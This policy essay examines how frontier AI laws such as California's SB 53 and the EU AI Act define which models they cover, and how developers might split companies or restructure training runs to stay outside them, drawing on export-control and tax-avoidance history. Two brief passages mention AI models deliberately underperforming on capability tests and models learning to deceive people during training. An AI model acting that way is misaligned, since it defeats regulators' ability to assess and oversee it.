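Compute also leaves physical evidence. A training run of 10^26 operations needs thousands of advanced chips, and the company that owns them can confirm how long a customer used them without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Research spending is recorded mainly in a company's accounts, and someone has to decide whether an engineer's salary counts as frontier research or ordinary product work. There are disputes about how to count compute too, but an inspector can at least compare the developer's figure with the data centre's records. Toner and Fist, who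 summarized a series of expert workshops on frontier AI regulation, add that lawmakers could coordinate a compute threshold with rules for data centres.

Heim and Koessler also see the link between compute and money as an advantage. They estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about chip prices, and that a run of 10^25 costs about a tenth as much. A high enough threshold therefore exempts most start-ups and university researchers without any test of their size, at least until prices fall.

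Heim and Koessler argue that more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean greater risk, but that each link is imperfect. They therefore want compute to serve only as an initial filter. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and take a few basic precautions. The test results would then help determine which further precautions were necessary, and the developer could drop any precautions that proved unnecessary.

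This answers the complaint that compute thresholds cover harmless models, because wrongly covering a model leads only to a notification and some tests. It does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach the second stage. Heim and Koessler wrote before the release of o1 and thought improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They cited estimates that such improvements were equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute. By contrast, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in an October 2024 talk, which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, that reasoning was like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Brown was describing his own company's product, and the figure may hold only for some tasks, but even a small fraction of it would exceed the earlier estimates.

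A law can reduce this problem by applying its duties to all of a developer's models once one of them crosses the threshold. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took more than 10^25 operations. If a training run of that size had triggered duties for every model OpenAI built afterwards, the law would have covered o1-mini regardless of its size. It would still have missed a similar model from a company that had never done a large training run.

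### Capability triggers

A capability trigger targets the danger directly. Legislators worried about models that can help someone make a biological weapon can write a law for models with that ability, however much compute went into them. Maldonado favours this approach and wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop a capability-based definition of frontier models and a process for updating it. One reason is distillation, which can transfer much of a large model's behaviour to a small one at a fraction of the cost. Under a compute threshold, two models with identical capabilities can be subject to different rules.

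Capabilities are hard to measure. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answers, and that testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. Developers can choose favourable tests or design a model to score badly, and a model might also underperform deliberately. To check the results, a regulator might have to repeat the tests, which takes expertise that few governments have.

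A capability trigger could also discourage developers from testing their models for dangerous capabilities. If Merrow would become subject to a strict law once it found that its model can help make a weapon, it has a reason not to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public currently depends on large developers for much of what it knows about the risks. They would be cautious even about a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, because experts disagree about what would count as evidence.

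The two-stage design that Heim and Koessler propose largely removes the incentive to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities. If a large training run creates a duty to test the model, a developer that doesn't look breaks the law. The developer could still test badly, so the regulator would need testing standards or independent testers. Below the compute threshold, developers would have no duty to test, so the incentive would remain.

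Rules on use may not address problems that arise during training. A model may learn to deceive people at that stage, and its users will rarely be able to detect or correct this. Use-based rules can also cover far more people than legislators intend. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, under which a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement.

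### What size tests miss

The American state laws measure a developer's size by revenue, which may have little to do with the danger its models pose. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter critique written before the bill passed, argues that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." It cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies, most of which do not develop AI models, had sales above $500 million in 2024. It opposes the bill in general but accepts a practical case for exempting smaller developers, since compliance is expensive and could protect established companies from new competitors. In the bill's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require further legislation.

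A spending test would cover investor-funded laboratories with little revenue better than a revenue test would. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would fully cover such a laboratory if it spent $1.2 billion a year on frontier research, even before its first large training run. The common objection that size tests miss well-funded laboratories therefore applies much more to revenue tests than to spending tests.

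Both tests miss small developers whose models are behind the frontier but still dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan find this possibility more worrying than evasion. New methods can spread quickly. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek had replicated o1's general approach by January 2025. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, a law that covered only the largest developers would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer, though they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Even then, they would want entity-based rules, because the most advanced models would pose additional risks.

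Part of the disagreement is about what "frontier" means. Toner and Fist distinguish models at or beyond the current state of the art from models above a fixed level of risk. The first group changes as the technology advances, while the second keeps growing and eventually includes models that are years old. A high spending threshold suits a law about state-of-the-art models, because the most advanced developers tend to spend the most. A law about models above a fixed level of risk needs a capability trigger, or a compute threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient.

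### What financial regulators learned

The 2008 financial crisis led to a long argument about a similar choice between regulating companies and regulating activities. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior financial regulators. The council could designate risky companies that were not banks for stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve, or it could recommend that other agencies regulate a risky activity. It designated four companies, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. By 2019 none of the four was still designated, and official policy had shifted towards regulating activities.

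*Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019) argues that this was a mistake because the two approaches deal with different problems. AIG sold credit default swaps, which promised to pay investors if mortgage securities lost value, and a different part of the group lent out securities in return for cash. In 2008, AIG's trading partners in both businesses demanded cash at the same time, and the government had to rescue it. A regulator responsible for the whole group could have limited the total demand for cash, which separate rules for each business could not have done.

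Other problems in the crisis required rules on activities. Many mortgage lenders were too small to threaten the financial system individually, but their similar bad loans did great damage together. Supervising a few large companies would not have stopped them. AIG had also sold its swaps through a subsidiary without an insurance licence, so state insurance rules did not apply. A rule on selling swaps would have applied to any subsidiary that sold them.

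In their framework for the Bank for International Settlements, Borio and colleagues argue that activity-based rules work best when disruption of the activity is itself the danger and regulators can control that danger without considering the rest of the business. Entity-based rules, they argue, work best when a company's failure would bring down the activities it performs. They recommend using both where each can cover the other's weaknesses. Their labels describe a rule's duties, but the test also helps in choosing triggers, because a regulator that needs to supervise a whole company needs a trigger that covers the company.

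Borio and colleagues see activity-based rules as a natural starting point for regulating large technology companies that offer financial services, but generally insufficient because these companies combine so many services. BIS's *Fintech regulation* (2021) also finds a strong case for relying more on entity-based rules, despite the popular slogan "same activity, same regulation."

Frontier AI developers resemble AIG in some ways. A developer's models, security and internal systems can together create risks that none would create alone, as in the example of the autonomous model and the model with biological knowledge. Large developers are also fairly easy to identify. Kress and colleagues similarly found that financial regulators could tell which firms might be dangerous more easily than they could predict which new activities would be.

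The comparison is weaker on how the harm happens. Banking rules try to prevent a company from failing, but an AI developer can be profitable and well managed while someone uses its model to attack a hospital. By Borio and colleagues' test, that favours rules on the activity. The case for such rules is stronger still for models that anyone can download, because the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw them. These models are more like medicines, Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a product whose risk does not usually depend on what the company does after selling it. Small developers that all distil the same powerful model would also resemble the mortgage lenders, because each would be too small to meet a size test.

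Activity-based rules may be easier to apply to AI than to US finance. Kress and colleagues argue that US financial rules have patchy coverage because separate agencies regulate banks, insurers and investment firms. State frontier AI laws apply to almost anyone who trains a large enough model, so a developer generally cannot escape these laws by becoming a different type of company.

Entity-based rules are also easier to apply when they set a numerical threshold than when a regulator must designate companies individually. MetLife challenged its designation as systemically important and won in 2016, when a federal court faulted the Financial Stability Oversight Council for not estimating how likely MetLife was to get into serious difficulty or how much its trading partners would lose. Kress and colleagues think such estimates can't be made reliably. An AI regulator that had to predict the probability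 of a catastrophe would face the same problem, whereas a regulator enforcing a spending or compute threshold would only have to prove that the developer exceeded it.

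## Changing the training run to stay outside an activity-based rule

Corporate restructuring alone does little to help a developer escape a compute threshold, because the duties fall on whoever trains the model, whether that is Merrow, a subsidiary or a company that buys Merrow's training team. Unless several companies divide one training run between them, a developer that wants to stay at the frontier without the duties has to change how it trains its models. Whether that works depends largely on technical definitions, above all on which computation counts as training.

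Lawmakers have already dealt with some of the simplest changes. A chip can do more operations per second if it uses less precise numbers, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count every operation equally, regardless of precision. SB 53, in the copy held by AGORA, counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer gains nothing by switching to integers.

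### What belongs in the count

Under the EU guidelines, developers generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions. California's SB 53 has only one sentence on what to count, which covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Suppose Merrow's next model uses the following amounts of compute, in units of 10^25 operations. In these units, California's threshold is 10 and the EU's is 1.

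| Work | Amount | Does it count in the EU? | Does it count under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining kept in the finished model | 6.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Training thrown away after a fault | 0.6 | Probably not | Unclear |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 | Yes | Unclear |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Training a separate model to score answers | 0.3 | No | Unclear |
| **Total** | **11.1** | **10.2** | **8.7 to 11.1** |

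The model is far above the EU's threshold by any method. It is a frontier model under California's SB 53 only if a court reads the law broadly.

Synthetic data is material that one model produces for training another. The EU guidelines count the compute used to generate it, even for rejected samples, so if Merrow generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from everything else on the internet. That is a good reason to excuse a company that downloads the data, but the company that generated it knows it is synthetic. Merrow could therefore take 1.5 off its EU total by publishing the data. A better rule would count the compute against whoever paid to generate the data, whether or not it is published. California could add a sentence saying so without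 changing its threshold.

When a training run goes wrong, engineers usually return to an earlier saved copy and discard the work done since. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns against leaving out abandoned attempts, which is right when the aim is to account for what a model cost to develop. Those attempts matter less for a threshold meant to predict what the model can do, because the discarded work left nothing in the model. But it is hard to prove that a developer discarded it. A law could require developers to keep a log of saved copies and to count any work whose weights or data reached the finished model. SB 53 also has a partial safeguard, because its coverage starts when the run starts, so even an abandoned run can make Merrow a frontier developer.

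Reinforcement learning uses compute mainly in two steps: the model generates many attempts at each problem, and the developer then adjusts the model according to how well they scored. If only the adjustments counted, Merrow's 2.2 might shrink to 0.5. Both texts seem to include the attempts, and a few extra words would make this explicit. The EU guidelines exclude separate models that score the attempts. This makes little difference while those models are small, and the Commission has said that its list of exclusions may change. The guidelines also exclude safety testing, which is sensible because counting it would give a developer close to the threshold a reason to test less.

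### Checking the estimate

The EU guidelines offer two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × time × peak speed of each chip × average utilisation

Merrow's first model used 30,000 chips for 8.64 million seconds. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and the run achieved 40% of that, the total is 1.04 × 10^26 operations. At 30% utilisation it would be 7.8 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. The data centre's records show how many chips ran and for how long, but the utilisation figure comes mostly from Merrow's own measurements.

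The other method estimates compute from the size of the model and its training data. For many large language models, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. If Merrow's model has 600 billion parameters and trained on 28.8 trillion tokens, compute is 6 × (6 × 10^11) × (2.88 × 10^13), or 1.04 × 10^26 again. A regulator that asked for both estimates would notice if Merrow had understated its utilisation, but the guidelines let developers choose either method.

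They also accept estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, within 30% of the true figure. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 might really have used 1.17 × 10^25 and crossed the EU's threshold. It helps that providers must document their assumptions and keep monitoring their compute. A simple further fix would be to require notification whenever the margin of error includes the threshold.

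### Building on an earlier model

Suppose Merrow uses distillation, training a "teacher" with 2 × 10^26 operations and then a smaller "student" on its answers with 2 × 10^25, including the compute used to generate the answers. The EU guidelines count that compute if the answers are private but exclude the teacher's training. The student is therefore above the EU's threshold, although a student trained with 8 × 10^24 would be below it. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. Merrow would still be a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, even if it never released that model. But the student would not be a frontier model, so Merrow could release it without a transparency report. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report safety incidents involving such models.

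*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), written before SB 53 passed, proposes two fixes. One is to cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold. The other is to lower the threshold for students by the factor by which distillation reduces compute, which the paper estimates at up to about ten. The student threshold would then be 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The evidence for a factor of ten is loose. In one set of experiments the paper cites, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction, while another model used 50 times less compute than its teacher.

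A rule based on the teacher avoids having to estimate the saving, but it would also cover a tiny student that only summarises emails on a phone. Legislators could limit the rule to students made by the teacher's developer or its affiliates, and exempt those that score poorly on standard tests. An outside company may not know how much compute went into a model whose answers it buys. SB 53's transparency reports would at least show whether the teacher is a frontier model, but there is no such report if the teacher is never released. In the EU, keeping a teacher in-house may not keep it outside the law, as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues.

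Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no arithmetic. If Merrow merged two models that each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the total under the EU guidelines would be 1.2 × 10^26. Under SB 53, Merrow could argue that the total was still 6 × 10^25. California could adopt the EU rule and clarify that training shared by both models counts only once. If both models began as copies of the same 5 × 10^25 model and each had 1 × 10^25 operations of further training, the total would then be 7 × 10^25.

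The EU rule also covers a developer that enlarges a trained model by adding parameters, because the compute used to train the original weights still counts. Pistillo and Villalobos would also lower the threshold for enlarged models, since this method can save 20% to 76% of the compute. Lowering it for one technique seems hard to justify when ordinary efficiency improvements get no such adjustment.

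Many developers keep training a model after its release. If Merrow's model starts at 8 × 10^25 and gets another 5 × 10^24 every month, it passes 10^26 in the fifth month. The European Commission treats everything the provider does after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the total keeps rising even if Merrow gives an update a new name. The same is true under SB 53.

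Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only once it totals more than 15% of the original training compute. They calculate that about 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction errors by 2%, the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable. Their rule would exempt the many people who make small adaptations to existing models. But Merrow could also add 1.2 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 and stay outside the law, despite a total of 1.02 × 10^26. The calculation is also based on pretraining data, and they acknowledge a case in which less than 1% more compute greatly improved a model's results. An exemption for small changes makes more sense for outsiders than for the original developer, which has the records to count all the compute.

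### Compute used to answer

Neither SB 53 nor the EU guidelines count the compute a model uses to answer questions once it is in service. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

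One proposal is to convert the extra computation a model uses when answering into its training equivalent. If Merrow trained a model with 2 × 10^24 operations and let it use 1,000 times the usual amount per answer, the law would treat it as if it had been trained with 2 × 10^26. This would be very hard to apply. The exchange rate differs from task to task, and customers often choose how long a model works on a question, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Merrow could not know before training which duties it would have.

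Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the expense may deter developers from relying on this method. That is plausible for a service with millions of users, but someone planning an attack may need only a few good answers. The cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. A more practical fix would leave the training compute count unchanged and require developers to test each model at the highest effort setting they offer. The law would still need another way to cover models that never cross the threshold.

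### How well compute tracks capability

For its list of models above 10^25 operations, Epoch AI tested how well it could estimate training compute from benchmark scores alone, using models whose compute was known. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. Compute and benchmark scores were thus closely linked among models of similar efficiency, but a factor of two or more matters a good deal near a legal threshold. DeepSeek-V2 was trained with 1.0 × 10^24 operations but scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. A model in Meta's Llama 3 family was trained with 6.3 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold, but scored like one trained with 2.0 × 10^25.

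Epoch didn't use this method for reasoning models such as o1, because the extra compute they use to answer may change the relationship. It thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are all probably below 10^25 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan had this kind of model in mind when they doubted compute thresholds.

By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 public models that it thought were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might have been. It could estimate a figure for 25 of the 33, and only two of those estimates exceeded 10^26 FLOP: 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CSIS's later count, for May 2026, is lower, at about eighteen models above 10^25 FLOP, probably because it leaves out many of the uncertain estimates.

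In Epoch's 2026 summary, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is barely more than Grok 3 took in early 2025, although models became far more capable in the meantime. Progress may have come mainly from better methods and more compute per answer, or developers may have trained much larger models and published too little for anyone to estimate their size. A regulator would need the developers' own records to find out which.

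### Nvidia's redesigned chips

Export controls provide the closest real example of a company redesigning its work to fit under a technical threshold. On October 7, 2022, the US government announced that companies would need a licence to export certain advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

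By November 2022, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a transfer rate of 400. The H800, a version of its newer H100 with the same change, followed in March 2023. Nvidia sold both chips openly and lawfully, so this was avoidance rather than evasion. The rule applied only to chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia reduced the transfer rate, which was the smaller sacrifice. Slower transfers hamper large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but engineers can work around much of the problem. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

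| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (GB per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

The government announced a revised rule on October 17, 2023. It dropped the transfer rate and required a licence for any chip with a score of 4,800 or more, which included the A800 and H800. It also covered chips with a score of at least 1,600 if they had enough processing power per square millimetre, so that buyers could not replace one large chip with several small, dense ones. Exporters had to notify the government before selling chips in a lower band, which for some chips began at a score of 2,400. According to *Legal Considerations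 for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait before the new rule took effect, but the redesigned chips had already been on sale in China for most of a year.

Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of 2,368. It was much weaker than the H100 for training but had very fast memory, which is useful for answering questions. In April 2025 the government moved from a general threshold to a decision about a particular product, telling Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or transfer speeds.

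The revised rule's density measure is a useful model for AI laws because it covered the next substitution in advance as well as the last one. The EU guidelines do something similar by counting private synthetic data and merged weights along with ordinary training. But export officials had an advantage over AI regulators because Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications, so anyone could see what had changed. A developer can redesign a training run without telling anyone outside the company.

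### Progress that moves models below the threshold

Nvidia made the A800 because of the export rule, but a developer may cut its training compute for other reasons. At $2 per chip-hour, halving the compute for Merrow's first model would save $72 million, which would be reason enough even in a country with no AI law. A rule against deliberate avoidance would not cover a cut made to save money.

A threshold can also go out of date without anyone trying to avoid it, when ordinary products come to exceed it. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly to protect American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*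 describes the controls as ineffective at best for several years.

The version of California's SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 tried to account for more efficient training. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute to be reasonably expected to perform at least as well as a 10^26 model from 2024, regardless of the developer's motives. The final bill replaced this second test with the $100 million cost condition, which narrowed its coverage.

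The May 2024 clause fixed its standard of performance at 2024 levels, so it would have covered more and more ordinary models as training improved. The EU's standard rises over time, because a model has "high-impact capabilities" only if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the time. This keeps the number of qualifying models small, but a dangerous model can stop qualifying merely because better ones have appeared.

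Someone also has to turn a standard of performance into a number that developers can use. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, US courts have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* therefore recommends that Congress expressly authorise an agency to define the term and update the definition. An agency allowed to change only the compute figure might be unable to respond when another measure became more informative. Ordinary rulemaking takes several months to several years, though Congress can set deadlines or shorten the procedure.

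The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, but it has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission had still not committed to a revision in April 2026, when tens more models were about to pass 10^25, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A higher threshold would exempt models that are no longer remarkable, but it would also leave even more small models that perform like large ones below it.

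### Capability tests and designation

A rule triggered by a model's capabilities would cover a small, powerful model that a compute threshold misses, but test results depend heavily on who runs the test. The developer has the most to gain from a low score, and even an honest developer has to decide which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that EU law does not require developers to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public classification that would make them visible.

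Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a low score, provided the developer can't choose or dismiss them freely. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the EU's AI Office held on how qualified and independent such testers should be. They also need enough access to the model, because testers who can fine-tune it on a task will often find abilities that ordinary questions miss.

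The law can limit the damage from bad tests by assigning the burden of proof. Above 10^25 operations, a provider that disputes the EU's presumption must give the European Commission evidence, such as benchmark results and forecasts. Its duties continue in the meantime, and the Commission can reverse a favourable decision if the evidence was misleading. The provider also can't rely on its safeguards. A model that could help someone make a weapon stays in the upper tier even if it has learned to refuse, which is sensible because safeguards can fail.

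They are much more useful below it. In principle, a model belongs in the EU's upper tier as soon as it matches the most advanced models, however little compute it took. But the guidelines left the tests for this to later legislation, and a small model's provider has no general duty to notify the Commission of high scores. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed the criteria for systemic risk among the work the Commission had given lower priority. Designation is therefore the practical route into the upper tier for small models.

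Designation partly solves the problem of models that nobody has tested. The Commission doesn't have to rely on test scores, so a provider can't block a decision by declining to run a benchmark. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model. Martino Lena explains that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

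It has few people to do this. The evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use and test results. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

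Another weakness is when the duties begin. If a model crosses the compute threshold and its provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can fine the provider, and the duties apply from the day the model crossed. If the Commission designates a model for its capabilities, the duties begin only when it informs the provider. A company with a powerful small model therefore avoids the duties for as long as officials don't notice the model. The EU could remove much of that advantage by backdating the duties to the day the provider had results showing what the model could do. It would also have to require basic tests for models well below 10^25, because otherwise providers would have a reason not to test. Outsiders can run such tests on publicly available models, so the requirement would matter most for models that developers keep to themselves.

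## Splitting a company or a training run to stay under a threshold

A size threshold that applies to each company separately gives a large business a reason to split into several small ones. Tax authorities have dealt with this for decades, and their experience is relevant to the revenue tests in the state AI laws. Activities such as cash deposits and training runs can also be split.

### The American surtax exemption

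In the 1960s, US companies paid a normal tax on all their profits and a surtax on profits above $25,000. The surtax exemption was meant to help small businesses, but a large business could claim it repeatedly by operating through many companies. In 1966 the normal tax was 22% and the surtax 26%, so each extra exemption saved up to $6,500 a year. The table applies those rates to a business with $250,000 in profit.

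| Arrangement | Normal tax | Surtax or extra tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $55,000 | $58,500 | $113,500 |
| Ten equal companies, each with its own exemption | $55,000 | $0 | $55,000 |
| Ten equal companies sharing one exemption | $55,000 | $58,500 | $113,500 |
| Ten equal companies paying 6% extra to keep their exemptions | $55,000 | $15,000 | $70,000 |

Until 1964, companies kept or lost their extra tax exemptions depending on why the taxpayer had divided the business, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer Co.* (1982). Congress then added a mechanical test. If one person owned at least 80% of each of several companies, they were a "controlled group" and had to share one exemption, whatever the owner's reasons.

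The 1964 law had two weaknesses. A group could keep its separate exemptions by paying the extra 6% tax in the last row of the table, which still left our business $43,500 better off than a single company. And the test did not cover two partners who each owned half of every company, because neither owned 80%.

In 1969 Congress began phasing out the 6% option and extended the test to companies owned by up to five people. Together, those people had to own at least 80% of each company. Their identical ownership, which is the sum of each person's smallest stake in any of the companies, also had to be more than 50%. For example, if Ann owns 70% of one company and 30% of another, and Ben owns the rest of both, together they own 100% of each. Each person's smallest stake is 30%, so their identical ownership is 60% and the companies are a controlled group.

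### The Vogel decision

Arthur Vogel owned 77.49% of a fertiliser company and 87.5% of the votes in a popcorn company. Richard Crain, who was not related to him, owned the other 22.51% of the fertiliser company and none of the popcorn company. Vogel's stakes met the 50% condition. The dispute was about the 80% condition, which the fertiliser company met only if Crain's shares counted.

A Treasury regulation allowed the five or fewer owners to reach 80% "singly or in combination", even if some of them owned shares in only one of the companies. The Supreme Court rejected the regulation by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan wrote that Congress had been concerned with companies that were really parts of one larger business, so an owner had to hold shares in every company to count towards the 80%. The fertiliser company could therefore claim its own exemption. By 1975 the exemption covered $50,000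 of profit, so a second one was worth up to $13,000 a year.

The government objected that the result would have been different if Crain had owned a single share in the popcorn company. Brennan accepted this because any mechanical test has a sharp dividing line, and added that owning a share would at least ensure that Crain knew about the other company. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought the statute was ambiguous and would have accepted the Treasury's reading.

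Davidson (1983), an article on the case, is subtitled "Supreme Court Paves the Way for Avoidance of Brother-Sister Controlled Group Status". Congress had already replaced the exemption with graduated tax rates, which a controlled group also had to share, so the definition still mattered. Congress did not drop the 80% condition for this purpose until the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. Vogel's identical ownership of 77.49% would now be enough to make the companies a controlled group.

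The case shows how an aggregation rule can fail even when everyone agrees on its purpose. Congress took 22 years to close a gap left by a few missing words about whose shares to count. Even so, the Court considered the mechanical tests more effective than the older rules about motive, which were still in force. It based this view on a 1972 law review article and cited no measurements.

### Splitting under Japan's value-added tax

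Japan introduced a 3% value-added tax in April 1989. A company normally paid 3% of its sales minus the tax it had paid on its purchases. A company with sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) could instead assume that its purchases were 80% of its sales, which meant paying 0.6% of sales. This option was meant to save paperwork, but it also cut the tax of any company whose purchases were below 80% of its sales.

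Suppose a manufacturer had sales of 1 billion yen and purchases of 650 million. It would normally owe 3% of the difference, or 10.5 million yen. Two companies with half the sales each would owe 3 million apiece, for a total saving of 4.5 million yen (about $30,000) a year.

Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, studied how often Japanese businesses split to stay under a threshold. The data came from an annual survey of listed companies and their domestic subsidiaries, which covered an average of about 14,800 companies a year. According to Onji's 2006 draft, the share of companies just below the threshold rose between 1988 and 1990. The density of companies (roughly, the share at a given size) rose by 12.4% at the threshold and 15.5% at sales of 475 million yen. It fell between about 570 million and 990 million, where splitting in two would have saved the most.

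The economy was booming at the time, so Onji reweighted the 1990 companies to match those of 1988 in industry, region, age and other characteristics. Changes in these characteristics explained only about 5% of the increase at the threshold. The same comparison for 1998 and 2000, when the 500 million yen threshold no longer existed, found no similar shift.

These results could have come from companies holding back their growth, so Onji also examined 7,619 new subsidiaries founded between 1985 and 1998. The share with sales below 500 million yen rose after the tax was announced, even after adjusting for industry and business conditions. Onji estimates that tax avoidance accounted for 10.7% to 12.7% of the subsidiaries founded from July 1988 to March 1991. Most of the response came within a year and a half of the tax taking effect, and savings of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company were enough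 to prompt it. Companies often separated their transport divisions, which could operate fairly independently.

Onji had no direct evidence of motive, and the sample covered corporate groups with a listed parent, which can shift sales between companies more easily than an independent business can. The shift was no stronger in industries with more to gain, perhaps because splitting costs more there. The lost tax revenue was modest, at about 22 billion yen in 1990. This was 3.4% of what the special treatment of small businesses cost the government, because most of the benefit went to companies that really were small or had not split for tax reasons.

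Japan had an aggregation rule, but it was easy to avoid. It added a new company's sales to its parent's only if the founders had contributed assets rather than cash and related parties held most of the shares. Even then, the law taxed the new company separately in later years if it was in a different industry. Onji describes a trucking group that founded a subsidiary as the tax bill was passing through parliament. The new company had the same address, telephone number and representative as an existing one, and their combined sales of 529 million yen would have put them over the threshold. Onji infers from their different industry codes and shareholdings that the tax authorities treated them separately.

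The Japanese government later lowered the threshold and brought the assumed purchases closer to actual ones. New subsidiaries became less likely to be small, but this trend began before the changes took effect, probably because businesses had already made the cheapest splits. The Japanese evidence therefore shows how companies respond to a weak aggregation rule, but it doesn't show how much a strong one would have reduced splitting.

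### Thresholds for whole groups

Since 2016, multinational groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue have had to report to tax authorities on their profits, taxes and employees in each country. The threshold uses the group's consolidated revenue, so dividing the business among subsidiaries makes no difference. To fall below it, a group has to reduce its total revenue, for example by selling a business or delaying sales.

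*The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Hugger, 2019) compared the revenues of 8,542 non-financial companies and groups in 2010–2014 with their revenues in 2016–2018. Before the reporting rule, about 235 a year had revenues up to 10% below the threshold. Afterwards about 30 more did, an increase of 12.6%. The increase grew from 6% in 2016 to 21% in 2018. Hugger also estimated how revenues would have been distributed without a threshold, and by that method the excess was 27.6%. Hugger's later article, *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting*, gives the same figure.

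The effect was about five times larger for private companies than for listed ones, which already had to disclose more. It was also much larger for groups with low effective tax rates, which presumably had more to fear from the reports. Almost three quarters of the groups that dropped below the threshold had exceeded it by less than 25% in the previous year, and more than 95% by less than 50%.

Hugger's estimates probably miss some avoidance. The sample followed existing companies, so it left out any new companies created by a split, and the database covers only about half of the groups that file reports. But a group can also fall below the threshold for reasons unrelated to avoidance, as the electronics company HTC did after selling part of its business to Google. Two other studies found no significant clustering, though one used only data from 2016, when Hugger's result was not significant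 either.

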